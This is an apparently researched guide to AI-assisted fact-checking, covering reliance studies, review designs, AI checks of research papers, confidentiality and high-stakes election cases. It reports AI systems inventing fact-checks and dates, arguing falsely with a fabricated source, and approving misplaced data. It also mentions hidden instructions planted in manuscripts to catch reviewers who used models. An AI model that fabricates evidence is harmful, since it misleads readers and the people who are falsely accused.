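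In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of people checking data-driven articles, 13 of 22 participants let the AI make the first assessment and kept the final decision. Six preferred to check by hand first. Participants who worked with AI or data tended to use the AI least. This suggests that expertise encourages caution, but the tool got 44 of the 45 verdicts on verifiable claims right, so the participants had almost no errors to catch.

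Studies of doctors provide better evidence about professionals. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including decisions by dermatologists and by specialists looking for growths in the bowel. When correct AI advice conflicted with a person's own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time. They rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. High performers were not systematically better than low performers at telling good advice from bad. In the one set of dermatologists who also saw explanations, the explanations did not increase the benefit of the advice.

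The main problem in these datasets was that people relied on the AI too little. In a test of whether hotel reviews were genuine, people on their own were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done much better by following it more often. This is a reasonable argument for AI-led checking, but the participants were judging short, self-contained cases, such as a photograph or a review, on which they could easily form an opinion. Someone who reads a finished draft about an unfamiliar claim may have no opinion of their own to compare with it.

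### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who seldom investigates a claim from the beginning might become worse at it, and so worse at noticing the model's mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged news items in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

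That decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. Tiredness or short-term dependence could explain much of the larger fall. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did include a group that never had AI. In one of its experiments, 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI that the researchers then took away. On the last three problems, people who had lost the AI solved 76%, compared with 89% for those who had never had it, and they also skipped more problems. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

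The best-known evidence about professionals comes from a study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

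A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used it. The doctors found at least one sizeable polyp in 29.7% of procedures before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. Some of them performed few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

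Spotting a polyp on a screen is also very different from working out what a political party has added together. The evidence is a reason to keep up the weekly manual checks, but it does not show that fact-checkers will lose their skill.

### What 100 drafts save and cost

The right amount of review depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose a manual check takes 180 minutes and reviewing a model's draft takes 60. One draft in ten is wrong, and reviewers miss a third of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but the share of missed errors is close to what Warren and colleagues measured.

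For 100 claims, manual checks take 300 hours and reviews take 100, so the assistant saves 200 hours. Of the ten wrong drafts, reviewers catch between six and seven and let through about three (3.3 on average). If each published error costs more than 60 hours, the saving is lost:

200 hours ÷ 3.3 errors ≈ 60 hours per error

That cost includes writing the correction, answering complaints and doing any legal work. It also includes damage to the desk's reputation, which is hard to express in hours. A misdated photograph might take an hour to correct, but a false accusation could easily use up all the time saved.

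The estimate of 200 hours saved is also too high. Redoing the 6.7 drafts that reviewers correctly reject takes the desk 20 hours. If reviewers also reject correct drafts as often as Warren and colleagues' participants did, the desk has to recheck another 24, which takes 72 hours. The saving then falls to 108 hours, and disappears if each missed error loses the desk more than about 32 hours. Underreliance accounts for most of this reduction, even though it doesn't cause the desk to publish any false statements.

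So far the example has assumed that manual checks are free of error, which they are not. People make mistakes even with the full source in front of them, as the 85.7% accuracy in Irons and colleagues' study shows. What matters is how many *extra* errors the assistant causes. Going back to the simple saving of 200 hours:

| Errors in 100 manual checks | Extra errors with the assistant | Cost per error that cancels the saving |
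|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 60 hours |
| 1 | 2.3 | 86 hours |
| 2 | 1.3 | 150 hours |
| 3 | 0.3 | 600 hours |
| 4 | 0.7 fewer | None, because the assistant saves time and errors |

A change of one or two percentage points in the manual error rate can therefore reverse the decision. Few desks know their own rate that precisely, and people who argue about AI-led checking often assume different rates. The table also gives all errors equal weight. If a model's errors tend to be more serious than a person's, such as inventing a quotation rather than misreading a date, the desk should give them more weight.

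### Five ways to arrange the review

A fact-checking desk can affect how many errors reviewers miss by changing what they see and when. The five arrangements below can be compared using the same 100 drafts.

**Judging before seeing the model's answer.** The reviewer reaches a verdict before opening the model's answer, as in the trial period before launch, so the model cannot influence the first judgement. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people then keep to their own view, which protects them from wrong advice but also makes them ignore a lot of good advice. Reviewing this way also takes the full 180 minutes, so the assistant saves no time. A desk could do this for one claim in ten, chosen at random, which would add 20 hours per 100 drafts. These claims could also serve as the desk's weekly manual checks.

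A less demanding option is to let the model collect the evidence but hide its verdict and explanation until the reviewer has noted a provisional conclusion. Irons and colleagues' participants took 30% longer with evidence passages than with the model's explanations but accepted far fewer wrong answers. In Si and colleagues' study, adding the passages to the explanation gave little protection when the explanation was wrong. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes per claim but were right about only 43% of these claims, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. This difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to hold the verdict back rather than show everything at once.

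If this order made each review 30% longer, reviewing 100 drafts would take another 30 hours. If it also cut the share of missed errors from a third to a fifth, reviewers would catch 1.3 more errors, or one for about every 23 extra hours. No study described here tested this order, so the benefit is a guess. The passages must also contain the decisive fact. Si and colleagues' search program found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people did much worse on the rest. Reviewers therefore need the full documents and need to be free to search for others.

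**Arguments for and against.** The model can write the best case for each side and leave the decision to the reviewer. In Si and colleagues' study, this raised reviewers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that the model's single explanation got wrong. On the claims it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because the model could also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. In its argument against the claim, the model correctly ranked Torre fifth, but in its argument in favour, it repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia.

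The value of this arrangement depends on how often the model is wrong. If ten of 100 drafts contained errors, reviewers at those rates would catch about two more of the ten but wrongly reject about 13 more of the 90 correct drafts. Rechecking those by hand would take 38 hours, or about 18 hours for each extra error caught. Reviewers would also need time to read a second argument. The figures come from GPT-3.5, and a newer model's arguments might be more honest or more persuasive. The arrangement probably suits disputed claims better than routine ones.

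Having a second person read the 93 drafts that the first reviewer approves takes 93 hours. If the second reviewer also misses a third of the errors, independently of the first, the number that get through falls from 3.3 to 1.1, and each error caught takes about 42 hours of review. But the errors that survive the first review are probably the most convincing ones. If the second reviewer catches only a third of them, each takes about 84 hours. The second reviewer should at least reach a conclusion before seeing the first one's comments.

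The desk could save time by sending on only the drafts the first reviewer is unsure about and a random sample of the others. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers whom a model had misled reported less confidence in their answers. The random sample is needed because Si and colleagues' participants were fairly confident even when they were wrong.

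Berger and colleagues tested a different use of the second person, in which one person and the AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In a simulation that combined decisions people had already made, this arrangement was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If a third of claims needed one, a desk that checked every claim by hand would spend 400 hours on 100 claims, compared with 300 for manual checking alone, so the arrangement improves accuracy but cannot save time.

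When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and the second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. A misleading statistic that both the model and the first reviewer accept would go straight through. Their agreement should therefore not replace the desk's normal editing, least of all for sensitive claims that need stricter sign-off.

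**Planted errors.** The desk can mix drafts with known mistakes in with the real ones and count how many of those mistakes reviewers catch. Irons and colleagues used false answers only for measurement, and no study described here tested whether planting errors makes people more careful. The best planted errors are real mistakes from the assistant's log. Irons and colleagues instead asked a model for plausible but wrong answers, then edited them so that their style didn't give them away.

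Reviewing 30 planted drafts takes 30 hours. If reviewers miss ten of them, the true share of missed errors is probably between 16% and 50%, a wide range but still better than a guess. Staff should know that the desk plants errors, and one person has to keep a list of the planted drafts and remove them all before publication. Adding all 30 to a batch of 100 would make errors three times as common as usual, which might make reviewers more alert than they normally are. Planting one error for every 20 real drafts would be less noticeable, but the desk would need 600 real drafts to collect 30 results.

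## Using models to check research papers

Fact-checkers have to read research papers because politicians, companies and journalists quote them. Journals and conferences also check papers before publishing them, and some now let models help. A model's check of a paper is harder to supervise than its check of a politician's statement. A fact-checker could see what was wrong with the one-in-six claim by asking what the party had counted, but may be unable to tell whether a paper used the right statistical test, or whether a model's objection to the test makes sense.

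Even specialists disagree about criticisms of a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all in the scientists' own subfields. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. A desk without a specialist therefore needs to find one before publishing a criticism of a paper's methods. A mistaken criticism can do a researcher lasting harm, because their job and funding depend on a reputation for careful work.

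Models can help confirm that references exist and support the text, check numbers and statistics, compare a paper's claims with other research, and extract data from many papers for a review.

### Invented and misquoted references

Software can look up every reference in a paper and flag the ones it cannot find. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, an AI detection company, ran the scan, and its staff checked each flagged reference. They confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these 53 papers before the conference accepted it.

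*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The researchers compared the cited titles with a database and searched for the unmatched ones by hand. About 300 papers (1.7%) cited at least one work that the researchers could not find.

The search by hand is essential. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were real but had mismatched database records or ordinary citation mistakes. The researchers had to look up the references to rule out these false alarms. If a conference rejected papers on the flags alone, it would penalize authors for references that exist. The audit confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, and 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference had at least one. Even a confirmed invention shows only that nobody checked that reference,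 and the paper's results may still be sound.

Misquoted references are probably a bigger problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) cites an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. Someone has to read the cited paper to find these errors, just as they would to check a model's own citations.

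In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers and clean copies. The table shows the share of planted errors that four systems found in the astrophysics papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked without tools. Claude Code used the same Claude model but could run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system.

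| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21% | 27% | 18% | 47% |
| Numbers | 79% | 91% | 80% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 71% | 76% | 74% |
| General | 58% | 56% | 73% | 82% |

Skepthical did best at finding citation errors because it always fetches and reads the cited papers. In machine learning, however, three other systems found 58% to 60% of these errors and Skepthical found 53%, apparently because the models had already learned that literature in training. A checker should therefore give the model the cited papers, especially in fields less covered by its training, and expect it to miss about half the errors even then.

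Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10% on clean copies, and objections to mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Other models and software did nearly all the judging, so the test does not show how much time an editor would lose to false alarms.

### Checking numbers and statistics

Models with tools are well suited to finding numerical errors, because the paper often contains everything needed for the calculation. Claude found 79% of the planted errors by reading alone and 91% when it could write and run short programs. For narrow tasks such as spotting inconsistent arithmetic, *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* recommends older rule-based programs, which are more reliable than language models but cannot take context into account.

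Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers on AI. Their program flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. One paper, for example, gave 500 steps for a procedure in the text but 1,000 in a table. The researchers themselves then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, and the other 16.8% were false alarms, nearly one per paper. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the program found 60% of them.

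Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers rated 86 as substantive. One of the worst invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

Many false alarms came from misreading the page. In one case, the software that converted the PDF to text dropped a square root sign, and the model then reported the correct formula as an error. In another, the model raised a false alarm because the paper used Z for a quantity that researchers usually write with a different symbol. A checker can often dismiss such flags quickly by opening the original PDF.

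If the same false-alarm rate applied to all 2,500 papers, about 2,000 of the flags would be wrong. Publishing every flag with names attached would leave hundreds of researchers defending correct work. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased their examples and did not name the papers.

Journalists can easily turn such a scan into an accusation. The headline of Cheng's (2026) report on it, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, means "AI audits 100 years of papers! 99.2% of top journals have problems", but the scan went back only to 2018. Cheng is more careful about another audit, in which AI agents tried to reproduce results from ICML 2026, also a machine-learning conference. The agents reproduced at least 80% of the claims in only eight of 92 papers, but Cheng warns that this is not evidence of fraud. Some authors had left out a file, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available. The agents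 may also have caused some of the failures.

*Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of AI reviews of biomedical papers, protects better against false accusations. It leaves out the authors' names for papers sampled from the literature, warns that its scores are not a judgement of misconduct, and gives people a way to contest them. These protections matter because the model read only the main text, not the supplements.

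### A wrong denominator, from flag to correction

Suppose a drug trial put 120 patients in each group, and a table in the paper reports relapses in "18/112 (15.0%)" of the patients on the drug and "36/120 (30.0%)" of the others. A model flags 112 as a mistake for 120.

The checker opens the PDF to make sure that the table really contains 112, then repeats the calculation:

18 ÷ 112 = 16.1%

18 ÷ 120 = 15.0%

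The figures in the table don't match, so the flag is worth investigating, but the calculation can't show which number is wrong. Eight patients may have left the trial early, in which case 112 is right and the percentage is wrong. The checker looks for a record of them in the notes under the table, the methods section, the supplement, the trial's public registration and any correction the journal has published. The model's proposed fix also needs checking. Bianchi and colleagues' program proposed 207 fixes for real mistakes, and only 157 were right.

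Next, the checker works out whether the mistake matters. Patients on the drug did better by 15.0 percentage points with one denominator and 13.9 with the other, so the paper's main conclusion probably still holds. A statistician should confirm this.

The checker then writes to the corresponding author, quotes the table, shows the calculation and asks which number is correct. The desk publishes nothing while it waits. If the author finds a mistake in either number, the next step is to ask the journal for a correction. The author might instead explain that the percentage comes from a method, described in the supplement, that estimates results for missing patients. The checker would confirm this with the statistician and log the flag as a false alarm.

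If the author doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the checker can write to the journal's editor. If the desk decides to publish, it can safely state that 18 is 16.1% of 112 and that the paper does not explain the difference, but not that the researchers miscounted their patients. Even a flag that uncovers no error could take an hour of the checker's time and another of the author's, so the desk should send authors only the flags that pass its own checks.

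### When a computer checks the proof

An empirical claim, such as how many patients stayed in a trial, always depends on records of what happened, because calculation alone can't establish it. A mathematical proof can be checked without such records if mathematicians write it in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the reasoning of the person or model that wrote it.

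People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they intended. If someone typed "greater than" where the theorem requires "greater than or equal to", the program could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. To rely on the result, mathematicians need to check the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter than the proof.

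Most published mathematics has no formal version, and checking it with a model still takes an expert. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five flags were correct. That is encouraging, but five flags are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed. Castillo-Ramirez also says that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so a fact-checker may find no sign of a problem that specialists already know about.

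### Comparing a claim with other research

A model can sometimes detect that a paper contradicts the wider literature. Bianchi and colleagues' program had no search tool, but it correctly flagged a paper that gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. Judging whether a finding is new or surprising is much harder.

In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, three AI agents had access to each manuscript, its code and supplements, and the web. The scientists rated 82% to 86% of the agents' criticisms as correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The agents' criticisms were therefore wrong about twice as often as the best human's. One of the main causes of these errors was the agents' limited grasp of the subfield's methods.

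However, the agents' correct criticisms were more often important, and about a quarter of all their criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The scientists spent 469 hours judging which of 2,960 criticisms were good, or a little under ten minutes on each. The criticisms covered every aspect of a paper, so these figures are not specific to comparing papers with the literature.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's ratings of papers from two 2024 meetings in finance and economics predicted which ones three leading journals would publish within two years. Its ratings of correctness and writing helped, but its ratings of originality and significance, which depend on knowing what others have done, did not improve the prediction. GPT-4o is an old model, and publication is an imperfect measure of quality. For now, a fact-checking desk can use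 a model to find related studies but should ask a specialist what those studies show as a whole.

### Extracting data for reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and combines their results. Researchers first screen a long list of articles, then copy details from the relevant ones into a table. The University of Geneva's press release *Is AI better than humans to perform Meta-analyses?* (2025) reports that an AI system screened articles with over 97% accuracy, did better than people and found some errors in their decisions.

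As with verdicts, high accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. If 50 of 1,000 articles belong in a review, a system with 97% accuracy makes 30 mistakes, all of which could be relevant studies it rejected. Researchers should ask how many relevant studies the system missed, because missing even one could change the review's conclusion, while wrongly keeping an article wastes only a few minutes.

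Models can also give false reassurance about extracted data. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of details from ten sources and asked a model to check it. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages. It approved all 40 cells whose contents were in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. Such details can be persuasive; in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw a model's explanation rated their trust in the AI that extracted the data at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article.

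Some reviews also score the quality of each study, and the score can depend on the model. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance of published randomized clinical trials*, three models scored the same trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should include. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A review that excluded trials below 70% could keep or drop the same trial depending on which model scored it.

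### Models as peer reviewers

In peer review, researchers in the same field read a manuscript and advise an editor on whether to publish it. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers found only about 27% of the methodological errors that had been planted, without their knowledge, in papers on clinical trials. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust extended this test to 15 models in 2026. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors. On newer papers, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99%.

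This is strong evidence that models can find standard methodological errors. The scoring deserves some caution because two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews (Gomenyuk, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Gomenyuk gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many unfounded objections authors would have to answer.

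Models are worse at detecting missing information than other kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and an editor who combined several systems would have to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

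Models also have difficulty detecting faulty reasoning, as Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. In *SciReview*, a test in which experts planted conceptual errors, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom found every error in a text.

Recommendations about whether to publish vary even more. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews. Some of these recommendations may be justified, because a published article can have serious flaws. The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, and a model that objects to every article cannot help an editor choose between them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models caught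 it between 17.0% and 60.5% of the time.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons that disagree with each other. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

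In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but argues that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish. One way to do this is to add an AI review alongside the human ones, as the AAAI-26 conference did for 22,977 papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues' results favour keeping the human reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so a panel of only models would lose much of the variety that human reviewers provide.

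### Keeping manuscripts confidential

Authors send unpublished manuscripts to journals and conferences in confidence. A reviewer who pastes one into a chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it, which may store the text or use it for training. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most computer science conferences either ban reviewers from using language models or allow only limited uses.

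ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use them. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. They could upload a manuscript only to a tool that does not train on users' data and limits how long it keeps that data. Such tools included business subscriptions, personal accounts with training switched off, and models run on the reviewer's own computer. Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29.4% of papers.

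In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers used hidden instructions to the model to catch several hundred reviews that broke the rules, and rejected the offenders' own submissions. Software that detects AI-written text is a riskier way to enforce a ban, because it often labels a review AI-written when a person wrote it and a model only polished it. At a large conference, even a low false-alarm rate could lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations.

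For some papers and reviewers, the conference chose the policy at random. The acceptance rates under the two policies were almost the same (27.0% and 26.5%), so the ban had little measurable effect on decisions.

Journals set their own rules. Geekweek Interia reports that medical publishers would have to change their procedures before they could use models widely. A reviewer who wants to upload a manuscript to a model should first get the editor's written permission.

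Fact-checkers may receive a paper under embargo, or from someone who was not supposed to share it. They should use a tool that meets at least ICML's privacy conditions, and treat a leaked manuscript like any other confidential document from a source. Often they don't need to upload the paper. For example, they can check a suspicious denominator with a calculator.

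## Safeguards for high-stakes checks

A *high-stakes check* is one in which an error could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as a check on voting, health, war or an accusation against a named person. A desk that reviews every check in the same way will spend too much time on low-stakes checks, such as those of old photographs, and too little on high-stakes ones. It should sort checks by stakes before anyone opens the assistant, and use the model for less of the work as the stakes rise.

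### Five questions for sorting checks

An editor can judge how high the stakes of a check are by imagining the worst mistake the desk could plausibly publish. That mistake could be a wrong rating of "true" just as easily as a wrong rating of "false".

| Question about the mistake | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | A reader repeats a wrong date | A patient stops taking a medicine |
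| Can anyone reverse it? | A correction puts it right | A voter has missed the election |
| How many people does it affect? | A few hundred readers | A whole constituency |
| How long until a correction reaches them? | An hour, before anyone acts | Days, after the polls close |
| Does it accuse a named person? | No | Yes, of a crime |

The editor should go by the most serious of the five answers instead of averaging them. A false accusation against a private citizen may affect only one person but ruin that person's life. A seemingly minor error, such as the wrong closing time for a polling station, can make people miss their chance to vote, and a later correction can't undo that.

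A person should do this sorting, because a model might class a dangerous claim as routine. Anyone on the desk should be able to raise the level, but only an editor should be able to lower it, and the editor should record the reason in writing. The level can also change during a check. For example, a check of an old street photograph becomes high-stakes when somebody adds a caption naming a man in it as a suspect.

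### Three levels

A desk could turn the answers into three levels like these. They are a starting point, not an industry standard.

| Level | What the model may do | Evidence the desk needs | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine, such as an old photograph with a wrong caption | Search, translate, extract, draft and propose a verdict | A primary source or an earlier check that a person has opened and read | One editor |
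| 2. Serious, such as a politician's misleading statistic | The same, but the checker notes a provisional verdict before seeing the model's | The primary source, and a request to the speaker for a response | The checker and an editor |
| 3. High-stakes, such as voting rules, medical advice, war footage or an alleged crime | Find leads, transcribe, translate and compare documents | Primary material that people have verified, a second independent line of evidence, an expert where needed, and a real chance for anyone accused to reply | Two editors, one of whom has not worked on the check, and a lawyer if the check accuses somebody |

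The one-in-six claim about Scottish waiting lists would be level 2. A model could find the three lists and add them up, but the checker would decide what the total meant before reading the model's interpretation.

At level 3 the model proposes no verdict, because reviewers miss too many wrong verdicts and the checker has to do all the reasoning anyway. People who expect AI-led checking could reasonably object that this loses a chance to catch human errors. The desk can keep most of that benefit by using the model as a critic. Once both editors have written down their conclusions, someone asks the model for the best evidence against those conclusions, and a person follows up on whatever it finds.

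Small teams would find it hard to provide two editors, and 35.5% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey have five or fewer full-time employees. But 81% already collaborate with other fact-checkers. Two small organisations could agree to read each other's level 3 checks if they first settle how to handle confidential material.

### A confession two days before an election

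In a hypothetical country that votes on Sunday, a 20-second video starts to spread on messaging apps at nine on Friday morning. It appears to show a mayoral candidate saying, "I took the money, and I'd do it again." Checking this video is level 3 on all five questions.

A reporter saves the clearest copy of the video and notes where and when it appeared. The clip is already public, so the desk can give it to an outside model, but the name of the reader who sent it stays out of the prompt. The assistant may then:

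- transcribe the clip, with the time of each phrase;
- search for earlier copies, using still frames;
- list details that could identify the room or the date;
- look through the candidate's past interviews for the same words, clothes or background.

The reporter should not ask the assistant whether the video is real. The Star's *AI's blind spot* (2025) describes how people in the Philippines asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot did not recognise that the picture was fake, although it had generated it.

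Specialised detectors also make the opposite mistake, flagging authentic images as AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard. The tools made this mistake on 13.33% of authentic-image checks overall, and the worst tool did so on 40%. Suppose half the suspicious images a desk receives are fake and a detector catches 90% of the fakes. Out of 100 images, it would flag 45 fakes and, at the combined error rate, about seven real ones, so 13% of its alarms would be false. At the worst tool's error rate, 31% would be false. The audit covered still images, so error rates for video may differ. A desk that relied on such an alarm might help a candidate deny a genuine confession.

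The scores are also hard to explain to readers. Fengler describes research by Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University in which fact-checkers complained about results such as "60–70% AI-generated", which leave readers to guess what the remaining 30% means.

By noon the assistant has found a podcast from March with the same shirt and microphone. The reporter listens to the whole episode. The candidate said, "They'll tell you I took the money, and I'd do it again. It's a lie." Somebody had cut the first three words and the last three. The desk needed to know whether the clip was misleading, which an AI detector can't determine. Even a perfect detector would have passed this clip, because nothing in it is AI-generated.

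People do the rest of the check. The reporter phones the podcast's host, confirms the date and asks for the original file. The reporter also asks the candidate for a response and contacts the account that first posted the clip. These calls may turn up evidence that no search would find, such as a second recording. A colleague who has not seen the reporter's notes then compares the clip with the full episode.

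The editors also have to weigh the harm of each decision, including the decision to wait.

| Decision | If the clip is misleading | If the confession is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Call it misleading | Voters learn this in time | The desk wrongly clears the candidate |
| Call it genuine | The desk accuses an innocent person, with no time to correct it | Voters learn this in time |
| Report only what the desk has established | Voters have a reason for caution | Voters may doubt something true |
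| Publish nothing before the vote | The clip spreads unanswered | Voters get no independent confirmation |

They can't leave this decision to a model, because it depends on how much weight they give to each harm, and they will be accountable for it. They should also consider how far the clip has spread, because if only a few hundred people have seen it, an article could introduce it to thousands more.

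The two editors and the lawyer approve an article on Saturday morning, once they have the full recording. The article includes the complete passage and reports that the clip leaves out words that reverse its meaning. It does not claim that the candidate never took money, because the podcast cannot show that.

If the assistant had found no podcast, the editors would have faced a harder choice between waiting and publishing a short note on Saturday evening. The note would have included the time the clip first appeared, the candidate's denial and a statement that the desk had not established whether the clip was genuine.

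A level 3 check needs more than the ordinary log of prompts and answers. The desk should record who set the level and why, the file as it first arrived, every call (including unanswered ones), and each editor's reasons for publishing or waiting. It should keep the names of confidential sources in a separate file that fewer people can open.

### When the public asks a chatbot

The recent failures fall into two groups. In one, members of the public asked a chatbot directly and nobody reviewed the answer. In the other, journalists used a tool inside a newsroom that had editors and rules.

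Several of the 39 major errors in Full Fact's 2026 trial concerned the war with Iran. One video showed a fire in Glasgow, close to the city's main railway station. Grok wrongly identified it as Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, named a street there and said the video matched footage that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. The exact date and street made this answer sound carefully researched, and one of the Gemini models appeared to confirm the month by also dating the video to October 2024.

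The missing safeguard was a comparison with the original. Anyone who looked for the Israeli post and tried to match it with the video, frame by frame, would have found that the evidence did not exist. Full Fact was running a test, so the errors did no harm, but a reader who asked the same question could have been misled.

In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC showed an aerial shot that some people suspected was old. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025), Grok's answers to users on X dated the shot to 2017 for much of a week, citing "multiple fact-checks" and a community note. The footage was new, the fact-checks did not exist, and the note was only a proposal that had not passed any check. The error spread, and Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, in a post he later deleted.

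Two safeguards were missing here. Nobody opened the note to see whether volunteers had approved it, and people repeated the accusation without first checking when MSNBC had filmed the shot. Under the five questions, this was a level 3 check because it involved an accusation that a named organisation had deceived its viewers.

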